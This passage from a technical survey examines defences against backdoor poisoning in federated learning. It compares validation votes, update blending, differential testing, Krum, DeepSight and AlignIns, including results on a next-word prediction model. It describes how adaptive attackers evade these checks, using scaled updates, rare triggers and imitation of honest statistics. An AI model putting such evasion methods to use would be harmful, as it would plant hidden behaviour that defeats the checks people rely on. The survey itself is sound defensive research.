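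The validator now has one point for each step from one global model to the next. It judges whether the newest point is unusual using the Local Outlier Factor, a standard measure that compares the distances between a point and its k nearest neighbours with the distances between those neighbours and their own neighbours. A value near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a value well above 1 means the point is isolated. Andreina and colleagues set k to half the look-back window ℓ. The validator votes to reject if the newest point's factor is higher than the average factor of the last ℓ/4 accepted updates. With ℓ = 20, it uses ten neighbours and averages five earlier factors.

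An honest update can easily be a little above average, so this threshold is strict and a single validator raises many false alarms. When the server validated alone on CIFAR-10 with a window of 10 or 20, it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models. Combining several validators' votes makes the decision more reliable.

### Choosing the quorum

Malicious validators can vote to accept a backdoored model or to reject a clean one. Honest validators can also be wrong, particularly if they have few examples of the affected classes. Suppose that n_M of the n validators are malicious and that a share ρ of the honest ones judge the model correctly. There are then ρ(n − n_M) correct votes and up to n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) wrong ones. The quorum q must be low enough for the correct votes to reject a backdoored model, and high enough that the wrong votes cannot reject a clean one:

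n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) < q ≤ ρ(n − n_M)

Andreina and colleagues choose the highest value allowed, q = ρ(n − n_M).

For example, with n = 10, n_M = 2 and ρ = 0.75, six of the eight honest validators judge correctly and two do not. The two malicious validators can raise the number of wrong votes to four. The quorum can therefore be 5 or 6, and the formula gives q = 0.75 × 8 = 6.

This quorum fails if the server picks three malicious validators, because only about five of the seven honest ones would judge correctly. A random group of ten from a large pool includes three or more malicious participants about 7% of the time if 10% of the pool is malicious, and about 32% of the time if 20% is. The server therefore has to set q to allow for more malicious validators than the average draw would include.

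### Why validators don't need trigger inputs

In Andreina and colleagues' experiments, no validator had any pictures with the trigger. BaFFLe relies instead on the extra errors that a new backdoor tends to cause on ordinary pictures. Training the network to label some cars as birds changes weights that it also uses for other cars and birds, so any validator with enough pictures of either may notice the errors.

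Comparing each change with earlier changes also helps when participants' data differ. A hospital with unusual patients may always see a high error rate, but it compares the latest change in that rate with previous changes on the same patients. Each validator judges each change against what is normal for its own data, so the server does not need one accuracy threshold for everyone.

An attacker can reliably train away a backdoor's extra errors only on data like the attacker's own. The protection therefore depends on whether the backdoor causes extra errors and on how much the validators' data differ from the attacker's.

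### What the original tests found

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants and on FEMNIST with 3,550. In each round, the server picked ten participants to train and ten to validate. Most tests started from a model that had trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was over 90% accurate. They trained it for 20 more clean rounds to build up a history, and then a single attacker submitted malicious updates in a few later rounds. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds. On FEMNIST, it made the model assign an entire class of characters to another class.

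The table shows the results when only participants voted and five votes were enough to reject a model. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between participants and server.

| Look-back window | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: missed attacks | FEMNIST: false alarms | FEMNIST: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
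| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a window of 20, BaFFLe detected every attack and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of clean rounds. When the server also voted, false alarms stayed below 5%. The paper's headline result of up to 100% detection with under 5% false alarms comes from these figures.

The results in the other two rows are less encouraging. On FEMNIST, the defence missed every attack with a window of 10, even though misclassifying a whole class is about as conspicuous as a backdoor can be. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the window was too short. The defence also raised no false alarms, so an operator would have had no sign that it was failing. On CIFAR-10, it missed up to 60% of attacks with a window of 30. Andreina and colleagues chose a window of 20 after seeing these results, but an operator who has never observed an attack could not choose it that way.

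The number of attacks was also small, with at most three in each of five runs, so each rate in the table comes from at most 15. A defence that misses 18% of attacks would still detect all 15 about one time in twenty.

Andreina and colleagues then tried an adaptive attacker, who knew the method and its settings and submitted only malicious models that passed the check on the attacker's own data. When participants and server voted together, they detected all of these attacks. Participants voting alone missed 11% under one division of the data and none under the other two, while the server alone missed 33% under two of the three. This supports the idea that attacks are harder to hide from checks on scattered private data than from a check on a single test set. But the evidence is thin, since 11% is probably one miss in nine. Under another division, participants missed 11% of the ordinary attacks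 but none of the adaptive ones, which is more likely chance than a real advantage.

At least five of the ten validators noticed most of the adaptive attacks. Andreina and colleagues therefore assume that at most half of the honest validators misjudge a model, and estimate that the vote can tolerate up to three malicious validators out of ten. This estimate accounts only for honest validators who miss a backdoor. If half of the honest validators could also wrongly reject a clean model, no value of q would satisfy the inequality, even without malicious validators.

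### A retest that BaFFLe failed

Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 while evaluating their own defence. The attacker trained the malicious model with a penalty meant to keep it looking normal, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had proposed. BaFFLe did not stop the attack, and backdoor accuracy was 80%.

Rieger and colleagues' setup differed from Andreina and colleagues' original test in two important ways. First, they used a less mature model, starting at round 100 and giving BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build a history. Andreina and colleagues had used a model with 10,000 rounds of training, or had switched the defence on after about 500 rounds to avoid early false alarms. Second, the attack was different. The original test used a scaled-up malicious update, and its adaptive attacker selected models by whether they passed the check.

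Rieger and colleagues attribute the failure to BaFFLe's method. It checks only final predictions, which an attacker will always try to keep inconspicuous, and it assumes that a backdoor changes the predictions for ordinary inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the retest cannot confirm it, because the immature model could also have caused the failure. Rieger and colleagues were also promoting a competing defence. Still, the result shows that BaFFLe's high detection rates do not hold for every attack and every stage of training.

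Another weakness of BaFFLe is that when it detects a backdoor, it discards the whole round, including the honest updates. *FLShield* points out that an attacker who poisons every round could stop training. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, about two thirds of the rounds include at least one malicious participant. Even a perfect detector would reject about two thirds of all rounds if the malicious participants attacked every time they were picked.

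### Testing blends of updates

The server could avoid this waste by having participants test each local model separately and then removing only the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method in which participants measure the accuracy of each other's local models, with some random noise added for privacy. In the comparison by Rieger and colleagues, the method did not help. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with it and 80% without any defence. They explain that the method assumes an attack lowers accuracy on the main task, but a good backdoor does not lower it.

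*FLShield* changes both the models that participants test and what they measure. Participants never receive a single local model, since a malicious validator might reconstruct training data from it. Instead, the server mixes several updates into what the paper calls a representative model. One version groups similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster. The other makes one blend per participant:

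blend_i = G + (1 − τ)u_i + τm_i

Here G is the current global model, u_i is participant i's update, and m_i is a weighted average of the other updates, giving more weight to those that point in a similar direction to u_i and none to those that point in the opposite direction. By default τ is 0.75, so a quarter of the blend comes from u_i. Malicious updates tend to resemble one another, so they are mostly blended with each other.

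Validators measure loss instead of accuracy. For each blend and each class, a validator reports

(average loss of G on its examples of the class) − (average loss of the blend on the same examples)

A positive number means the blend improves on the global model for that class. The server removes reports that look like outliers, averages the rest, and scores each blend by its worst class. It keeps the better half of the blends, limits the size of the original updates behind them, and averages those updates. Scoring by the worst class matters because a backdoor may affect only one class, and an average across classes would hide the damage behind good results on the other nine.

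In the experiments, 40% of participants were malicious. The table gives backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three attacks, including the green-car and Southwest Airlines attacks from the previous section. The last column shows the result if the server could remove all the malicious updates and no others.

| Attack | No defence | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, one blend each | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
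| Pixel pattern divided among attackers | 66.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Southwest planes | 85.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Green cars | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions did about as well as perfect removal. The Southwest result is the most interesting, because an accuracy test on CIFAR-10 would not detect that backdoor. The paper's explanation is that a malicious participant spends part of its training on trigger inputs, so it reduces the loss on ordinary inputs less than an honest participant does. Attackers could pass the check by using very few trigger inputs, but the backdoor was then too weak to work even without a defence.

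Another experiment compared loss with accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the scores of malicious and honest blends were indistinguishable when validators reported changes in accuracy per class. In a simpler attack that made the model mistake one class for another, the server accepted 26% of the malicious blends, compared with none when validators reported loss. The global model then classified only 25% of the attacked class correctly, instead of 89%. This is good evidence that effect validation can work where ordinary accuracy tests fail, if the defender measures confidence as well as correctness.

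The defence also needed the blending. It failed when validators tested local models directly, apparently because a model trained on one participant's data performs poorly on everyone else's. With blends, the validators' reports agreed well even when half of each participant's data came from a single class.

The paper also tested malicious validators who knew the method and falsified their reports. Without the filter for outlying reports, the server removed only 10% of the malicious updates. With the filter, it removed all of them in most tests and 90% in the worst case. But these attackers adapted only their reports and did not train their malicious models to keep the loss low on every class, which is the obvious way to attack a defence based on loss. Varying the number of trigger inputs tests only part of this attack.

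Keeping exactly half of the blends also means that, with one blend per participant, the server discards half of the updates even if everyone is honest. Participants whose data differ from the validators' are presumably the most likely to have their updates discarded, although main-task accuracy in these experiments stayed close to that of perfect removal.

### Generating inputs on which the models disagree

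If malicious and honest models behave alike on ordinary pictures, a defender can look for pictures on which they behave differently. Kim and colleagues do this with differential testing, a software engineering technique that runs several programs on the same input and compares their outputs.

The server starts with a few ordinary images and feeds them to every local model. It sorts the models into two clusters by their predictions, then alters the images slightly to move the clusters further apart. After 20 repetitions, the images bring out whatever difference most clearly separates the clusters. The server treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if it is far from the larger one and the larger one is compact. The altered images don't have to look like anything in particular or have a correct answer, because the server only compares the models with one another.

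Kim and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, of whom the server picked 10 per round. With one to three attackers, it caught every malicious model and wrongly excluded fewer than 7% of the honest ones. Malicious models gave unusually high probabilities to the attacker's target class on the altered images, even though the server knew neither the target nor the trigger. Twenty images were enough, which is much less data than an accuracy test requires. They could all come from one class, although false alarms then rose to about 9%.

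The attackers in these experiments tried to keep their weights close to the global model's, but did not try to match honest models on the altered images. The data were also only moderately uneven (α = 0.9). With more uneven data, the clearest difference might be between models trained on dogs and models trained on ships, rather than between honest and malicious models. *FedDefender* (2023) also applies differential testing to participants' models.

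### Planting a signal in the global model

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) takes a more active approach to detecting attacks in which malicious updates are statistically close to honest ones. The server uses out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike anything in the main task. For a model that classifies animals and vehicles, these could be pictures of handwritten digits.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Coward*, which proposes a successor to it. Before a round, the server gives these foreign inputs random labels from the main task and trains the global model on them. The model might learn, for example, to classify a few of the digits as birds. Honest participants tend to erase this association when they train on their own data, but if an attacker plants a backdoor whose target is also "bird", the backdoor helps to preserve it. The server then groups the foreign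 inputs by planted label and tests each returned model on them. If a model still gives the planted label to many of the inputs in any group, the server marks it as malicious.

The server thus needs neither the trigger nor data like the participants'. It also doesn't compare participants with one another, so honest models that differ a lot should cause fewer problems. Li and Dai report that the method consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with, across a wide range of settings.

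Li and colleagues found that this design can exclude honest participants. Neural networks often give confident predictions for inputs unlike their training data, and an honest participant's model might arbitrarily assign most of the digits to one class. The model then appears to have retained the planted labels for that class, so the server excludes the participant. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this skew toward one class occurred even when the server had planted nothing, and planting made it more common.

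Li and colleagues' own method reverses the test. The server plants an association that a later backdoor tends to erase, and treats a model as suspicious if the association has disappeared. A confident prediction is now a sign that the model is not malicious, so the same bias does less harm. They report that this improved detection in their own tests.

Differential testing and BackdoorIndicator are both forms of effect validation, but neither measures accuracy on the model's ordinary task, so the argument against accuracy tests does not apply to them directly. Their weak points are their assumptions. Differential testing assumes that the outputs of malicious models differ from those of honest ones in a recognisable way, and BackdoorIndicator assumes that malicious models behave differently on the planted data.

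### Secure aggregation and what the votes disclose

Of these methods, only BaFFLe works under ordinary secure aggregation.

| Method | What it tests | Who runs the test | Does it work if the server sees only the sum? | What participants disclose besides their updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error- and loss-based rejection | Global model with and without each update | Server | No | Nothing |
| Andreina and colleagues | New global model | Participants, optionally with the server | Yes | One vote per validator |
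| *FLShield* | Blends of updates | Participants | No | Change in loss for every class and blend |
| Kim and colleagues | Each local model on altered images | Server | No | Nothing |
| Li and Dai | Each local model on foreign inputs | Server | No | Nothing |

Kim and colleagues describe their method as suitable for encrypted weights, since the server only has to feed inputs to the local models and read the outputs. But secure aggregation doesn't let the server run individual models. To alter the images, the server also needs to know how the predictions respond to small changes in each pixel, which it can calculate exactly from the weights or estimate with many queries.

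*FLShield* normally assumes an honest server that sees every update. The paper also outlines a two-server version, in which each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. The servers create the blends together without either seeing a complete update. This protects participants only if the servers do not share their parts with each other.

Asking participants to validate also creates a new privacy risk. A vote in BaFFLe is a single yes or no, but it depends on private data. A malicious server could send a validator a model that is bad only at recognising ships, and a vote to reject would suggest that the validator has pictures of ships. The server could repeat this with other classes to learn roughly what data the validator holds. Rieger and colleagues warn about such fake validation requests, and have participants verify the server's code before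 they answer. BaFFLe needs only the number of votes to reject, so secure aggregation could in principle also hide the individual votes.

Reports in *FLShield* disclose much more. The validator sends a number for every class and every blend, and *FLShield* advises leaving a class blank if the validator has fewer than ten examples of it. In a network of hospitals, the server would learn from a blank that a hospital has hardly any patients with a certain diagnosis. Adding up the reports would hide the individual ones, but the server has to compare them individually to find the false ones.

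## Inspecting weights and updates

A backdoor changes a model's weights even if it doesn't affect ordinary predictions, so a server that receives individual updates can inspect them for signs of one. Most of these checks need no test data or help from participants, but they don't work under ordinary secure aggregation. The simplest checks compare updates with one another, while later ones are designed to infer what kind of training produced an update.

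### Choosing the update closest to the others

If nothing limits the size of an update, one dishonest participant can control the average completely. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Two attackers working together can also defeat a server that uses only the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One submits an extreme update that pulls the average away from the honest updates, and the other submits an update at the new average.

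Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. It gives update u_i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i. Here n is the number of updates and f is the largest number of malicious ones that the server expects. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the global model. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

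Suppose five participants change a weight by 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10 thousandths, and the server expects at most one attacker. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbors, which gives 13, 5, 2, 5 and 85. It keeps the third update, which has the lowest score, and discards the rest. If the 10 came from a hospital with unusual patients and the 3 from an attacker, the server would discard the hospital's update and adopt the attacker's unchanged.

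The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle value, which is also 3 here. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. If most participants are honest, the median lies between two honest values, so an extreme update can't move it far. But it can also discard what a minority has learned. If three of ten participants have pictures of kangaroos and raise a weight by 0.3 to recognise them, and the others don't change it, the average rises by 0.09 and the median stays the same.

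Other methods compare directions using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two updates and adds the products. The result is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Scaling up an update does not change the result. Some defences reject updates that point away from the majority. FoolsGold instead gives less weight to updates that closely resemble each other, on the theory that colluding attackers submit similar updates and honest participants do not.

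### Why honest updates look like outliers

Krum is mathematically guaranteed to choose an update that points, on average, roughly in the right direction for the main task, provided certain conditions hold. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n and assumes that honest updates are independent random estimates of the same gradient, the direction in which the training error changes fastest. The honest updates also must not scatter too widely around that gradient. With ten participants and two attackers, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length.

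Federated learning usually falls far short of this condition. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were almost at right angles to one another. If independent updates share a common average and are still nearly at right angles, that average must be tiny compared with the scatter around it. Even when the guarantee holds, it concerns progress on the main task, and an update can point in a good general direction and still carry a backdoor.

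Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, note that most defences of this type assume identical data across participants, and they design attacks that exploit uneven data. They propose averaging updates in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum. The group averages resemble each other more than single updates do, but one malicious update affects the average of its whole group. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) also reports that Krum degrades significantly on uneven data, and that coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means are sensitive to differences in how much individual weights vary.

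These rules can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, trained CIFAR-10 models with 20 honest participants. On evenly divided data, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 87.0%. On uneven data, Multi-Krum lowered it from 85.1% to 70.9%, and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, lowered it to 79.8%.

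### Estimating what a participant trained on

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a defence from some of the researchers behind CrowdGuard, is designed to avoid rejecting updates merely for being different. It estimates how varied a participant's training data were. An unusual update is acceptable if varied data produced it, but suspicious if it seems to come from training on one narrow task, as a backdoor often does.

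The evidence is in the output layer, which has one neuron for each label. Every training example mostly changes the neuron of its own label, so neurons for frequent labels change more. For each output neuron i, the server adds up how far its bias b and its incoming weights w have moved from the global model G:

E_i = |b_i − b_i(G)| + Σ_h |w_ih − w_ih(G)|

This is the neuron's update energy. The normalised update energy is its squared share of the total:

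C_i = E_i² / Σ_j E_j²

Suppose a model has three labels, with energies of 1, 1 and 4. Their squares are 1, 1 and 16, and dividing each by the total of 18 gives normalised energies of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.89. This suggests that one label dominated the participant's training data. Squaring exaggerates differences (without it, the shares would be 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67), so 0.89 doesn't mean that 89% of the examples had that label. Doubling the whole update quadruples every squared energy and leaves the shares unchanged, so an attacker can't hide the pattern by scaling the update.

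The third measure, threshold exceedings, turns these shares into a count. With P labels, the threshold is

ξ = max(0.01, 1/P) · (largest C_i)

and the server counts how many labels have a share above ξ. For a model with 50,000 possible words, the threshold is 1% of the largest share. Because the shares use squares, this amounts to counting the words whose energy is more than a tenth of the largest.

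In the example with three labels, the threshold ξ is a third of 0.89, or 0.30, and only one label's share exceeds it. A participant with energies of 2, 2 and 3 has shares of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53 and a threshold of 0.18, so all three shares exceed it. The server marks a model as suspicious if its count of such labels is below half the median count. If most participants have a count of 3, the boundary is 1.5, and the first model is suspicious because its count is 1.

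An honest participant whose photographs are almost all of dogs could produce the same pattern. The count measures how narrow the training was, which is only indirect evidence of a backdoor.

### Predictions on random noise

The remaining measure, division differences, uses a side effect of training. If a participant trains on many examples of one label, its model tends to give that label a higher probability on any input, even a meaningless one. The server therefore generates N = 20,000 random inputs s_m and computes for every label i

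D_i = (1/N) Σ_m f(s_m, L)_i / f(s_m, G)_i

where f(s_m, L)_i is the probability that the local model L gives to label i, and f(s_m, G)_i is the global model's. If the global model gives "bird" a probability of 0.10 on some noise and the local model gives it 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. Models trained on similar data should have similar ratios.

Division differences are a borderline case. They count as effect validation in that the server reads only outputs, and they resemble the differential testing of Kim and colleagues, who alter images until the models disagree. But the inputs here are random noise, which has no correct answer, and the server uses the ratios to infer something about training instead of judging how well the model works. DeepSight as a whole is mostly process analysis, and division differences are its one output test. Computing them took almost all of the roughly six minutes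 needed to filter and average 100 text models of 20 million parameters each.

### Grouping, voting and clipping

DeepSight combines the measures as follows:

1. The server groups the local models separately by their normalised energies, by their division differences and by the cosine similarity of the changes in their output biases. It repeats the grouping by division differences with three sets of noise. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, works out the number of groups itself.
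2. In each grouping, two models have distance 0 if they are in the same group and 1 if they are not. The server averages these distances and clusters the models once more.
3. It accepts a group if fewer than a third of its models are suspicious, and otherwise removes the whole group.
4. It shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median length of all updates, which is called clipping.
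5. It averages what is left.

If two models share a group by energies and by cosine similarity, but in only one of the three noise runs, their average distance is (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.22, so they will probably end up in the same final group. The server removes a final group of twelve models if at least four are labelled suspicious. A mistaken label on one honest model therefore does little harm if similar models are labelled correctly. An unusual honest model can also end up in its own group and pass, whereas Krum would discard it.

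After the last round, the server averages each group separately, including the removed groups, and sends participants the model for their own group. If malicious models went undetected but are in a separate group, honest participants don't receive their backdoor.

### The bind for the attacker

Filtering and clipping together make it harder for an attacker to plant a backdoor. Training a strong backdoor requires many examples with the same target label, which makes the update look narrow and therefore easier to filter out. If the attacker uses fewer such examples, the backdoor is weaker and the honest updates outweigh it. The attacker could scale up the weak update to compensate, but clipping undoes the scaling.

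Rieger and colleagues tested this on a system that detects malware in the network traffic of smart-home devices. The attacker wanted the model to treat traffic from Mirai, a family of malware, as harmless. Mirai's activity has several phases, and covering more of them makes the backdoor's training data more varied. The table gives backdoor accuracy averaged over nine types of device.

| Phases in the backdoor | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | Both |
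|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

Filtering stopped the simple backdoors but missed many of the complex ones, which were harder to plant. The combination did much better than either part, including in the middle rows where each part alone failed. In another test, only 5% of the malicious participants' data carried the backdoor. The filter missed every malicious model, but the global model's backdoor accuracy was still zero.

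This dilemma assumes that a weak contribution disappears in the average. That assumption is least certain for rare triggers, which honest training hardly counteracts, so small contributions might add up over many rounds. Rieger and colleagues did test DeepSight against the rare-input attack of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It reduced backdoor accuracy from 53% to 7%, below the 11% that a clean model reached through ordinary mistakes. Main-task accuracy was 81% with the defence and 86% without it.

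### How well DeepSight worked

The main comparison used the malware detector and a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. In the word-prediction test, 10 of the 100 participants in each round were malicious, and in the malware test, a quarter were.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy, word prediction | Backdoor accuracy, malware detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 100% |
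| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% |

FoolsGold treats very similar updates as suspicious. This worked on data from Reddit users, who write about different things, but it penalised honest participants in the smart-home test, where devices of one type produce similar traffic. DeepSight removed every malicious model and no honest ones in both tests. FLGuard, an early version of the defence FLAME, also stopped both backdoors, but about four in five of the word-prediction models it excluded were honest.

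Across 24 types of device, DeepSight reduced average backdoor accuracy from 86% to zero, while average main-task accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.5%. Some devices had larger losses. For one brand of light bulb, the share of harmless traffic that the model recognised as harmless fell from 100% to 84%. For one gateway, the filter caught no malicious models, and the later steps stopped the attack.

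The researchers also tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked. Some left the output layer unchanged, which hid the energies but prevented the backdoor from working. Others trained their models to match honest division differences and succeeded, but the other measures still exposed them. Another group submitted models with gradually stronger backdoors to bridge the gap between the honest and malicious groups. The server accepted 19 of these models, all with weak backdoors, and backdoor accuracy stayed at zero. These are better tests than many defences get, although the researchers designed both the defence and the attacks.

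The evidence is weaker for honest participants with narrow data. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, every participant had pictures of only one class. The filter raised no false alarms, because the median count fell along with everyone's counts, but it also missed all the malicious models. Clipping and averaging still stopped the backdoor. A mixed population would be a harder test. If most participants have varied data and a few have only pictures of dogs, the median stays high and those few fall below the boundary.

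### Comparing signs as well as directions

DeepSight relies heavily on the output layer, but other methods look for the backdoor elsewhere in the update. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that a single distance or angle for the whole update is too coarse, and that attackers can train their models to keep that measure normal. They cut one layer's update into many small fragments, mark those that are statistically unusual, and remove the participants with the most unusual fragments. With 5 attackers among 50 participants, the method caught all five for each of three kinds of backdoor. But it requires an estimate of the number of attackers in advance. The estimate in this test was ten, so the server also removed five honest participants.

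AlignIns, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives each update two scores. The first is its cosine similarity with the global model's weights. The second uses only signs, meaning whether the update raises or lowers each weight. For every weight, the server finds the sign that most participants chose. It then takes the 30% of weights that a participant changed most and computes

ρ_i = (number of these weights whose sign matches the majority) / (number of these weights)

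If seven of a participant's ten largest changes match the majority, ρ is 0.7. Leaving out small changes matters because a large network has millions of them, and their signs are mostly noise.

The server converts each score x to (x − median)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that score across participants. By default, it removes an update if either result is above 1 or below −1, so it also removes updates that agree with the majority too well. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length.

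A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, 32% of them would fall outside it, and with two independent scores about 53% of honest participants would fail at least one check. Extreme malicious scores would increase the standard deviation and so reduce false alarms.

In the original AlignIns experiments, 4 of 20 participants were malicious. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, AlignIns reduced average backdoor accuracy over three attacks from 54% without a defence to 1.8%, the same as perfect removal of the malicious updates would have given. Without an attack, AlignIns reduced main-task accuracy from 85.1% to 83.8%.

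Inspection accounted for only part of this. For one attack on uneven data, backdoor accuracy was 94% with the sign check alone, 78% with the cosine check alone and 47% with both. Adding clipping reduced it to 1.7%. Clipping is applied after the filter and doesn't identify malicious clients, so the inspection must have let through a good deal of malicious influence. The limits also needed careful tuning. Raising both from 1 to 2 standard deviations increased backdoor accuracy to 57% for one attack and 81% for another.

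Xu and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the sign check, and both failed. One copied the signs of a random honest update, and the other copied the majority signs, which gave it a suspiciously perfect score. Neither also tried to match the cosine score. The main-task accuracy of 88% suggests that these tests used evenly divided data, which is easier for the method.

### Finding the layers that disagree

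*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a backdoor often changes a few layers much more than the rest. For each layer, the server calculates the average cosine distance (1 − cos) between all pairs of participants. It selects the five layers with the highest averages in that round and clusters the participants using only those layers. The server provisionally trusts the largest cluster and treats everyone else as suspect.

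This first pass flags many honest participants with unusual data, so a second pass looks for mistakes in both directions. Using a fixed set of deeper layers, it scores each participant by

cos(L_i − L̄, ū)

where L̄ is the average local model and ū is the average update, both restricted to those layers. The server averages each participant's scores over time, so one odd round doesn't count for much. It then moves outliers from the trusted group to the suspects, and returns some suspects to the trusted group.

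The paper's explanation of this score doesn't fit its procedure. It describes high scores as typical of honest participants, but the algorithm treats suspects with low scores as honest. The procedure may still make sense, because a high score means a participant went further than average in the direction everyone was moving. In the experiments, malicious participants trained on their data five times per round and honest ones twice, so the score could partly reflect the extra training. An attacker who trained for as long as everyone else might be harder to find this way.

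Participants who remain suspects still contribute to the average. The server replaces the five disputed layers of each suspect's model with those of the most similar trusted participant, keeps the other layers, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. If 4 of 20 participants remain suspects and the server fully trusts the rest, the four together have 1.2/17.2, or 7%, of the total weight. An honest participant flagged by mistake therefore loses less than if the server excluded it. But any part of a backdoor outside the five layers stays in the average.

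Abacha and colleagues also retested AlignIns, again with 20 participants, 4 of them malicious, and unevenly divided data. The table gives average backdoor accuracy over three attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | AlignIns | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7% | 35.0% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.1% | 95.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 60.7% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 76.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

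FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of the malicious participants and flagged between 1% and 9% of the honest ones. Main-task accuracy was at most about three points lower than with plain averaging. *FLShield*, which had performed nearly as well as perfect removal in its own paper, failed in most of these tests.

AlignIns worked on CIFAR-10 when the data were spread evenly across participants, holding backdoor accuracy to 0.3%. When the data were uneven, it flagged a larger share of honest participants (40% to 42%) than of malicious ones (31% to 35%). The AlignIns paper, however, reports near-perfect results on the same dataset with similarly uneven data. The two papers used different networks, triggers and training schedules, and either paper's setup could have favoured its own method. At the least, the success of AlignIns depends on details an operator cannot choose, such as the attacker's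 trigger.

FedSurrogate also kept backdoor accuracy below 3% against three attacks that concentrated on particular layers or imitated honest updates, but one of them raised the share of honest participants flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16%. The paper reports no outside retest like the one for AlignIns, so its results deserve the same caution.

### An honest majority and a visible mark

All of these methods rely on an honest majority, since they use a median, the largest cluster or a set of nearest neighbours to define what is normal. A bare majority may not be enough. FedSurrogate kept backdoor accuracy below 2% when up to 35% of participants were malicious, but backdoor accuracy rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and to 75% when 45% were. The mathematical guarantee for AlignIns holds only if fewer than a third of participants are malicious.

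Honest participants must be the majority in every round. With ten participants per round, the guarantees for Krum and AlignIns both allow at most three to be malicious. If 20% of a large pool is malicious and the server picks ten participants at random, about 12% of rounds include four or more malicious participants.

The methods also assume that backdoor training changes the weights in a measurably different way from honest training. Mi and colleagues argue that it should, because the attacker trains on different data for a different goal, so the weights should move by different amounts and in different directions. But uneven data can hide this difference, and limiting the distance between the combined update and the honest average doesn't solve the problem. AlignIns guarantees such a limit, but the limit grows as data become more uneven, and Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that a small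 change to the weights can be enough for a backdoor.

Better measurements would make the trace of an attack easier to detect, but they would also reveal more about honest participants to the server. The server can use DeepSight's energies to estimate which labels dominate every participant's data, honest or malicious. Rieger and colleagues therefore call for a version that works without showing individual updates to the server.

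## What inspecting an update reveals about a participant

The privacy case against process analysis has four premises:

1. Process analysis needs individual updates or local models.
2. These carry information about the participant's training data.
3. Whoever inspects them can extract that information.
4. Secure aggregation prevents this, but only by hiding the individual updates that the inspection needs.

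If all four premises hold, a system can inspect its participants' models or protect their data, but not both. The first premise holds for the weight checks described so far, because they compare participants with one another. An inspector can extract more of some kinds of information than others, and secure aggregation hides less than the last premise implies.

### The mix of labels

The labels in a participant's data are among the easiest things to infer. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to label k. With the usual loss, −ln p, the gradient for the output bias of label k on a single example is p_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and p_k if it isn't. Only the correct label has a negative gradient, so the signs alone identify it. Averaged over a batch, the gradient is

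g_k = p̄_k − q_k

where p̄_k is the average of p_k over the batch, and q_k is the share of examples with label k. Suppose a new model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, and the gradient for "dog" is −0.5. Then q is 0.1 + 0.5, so about 60% of the pictures are of dogs.

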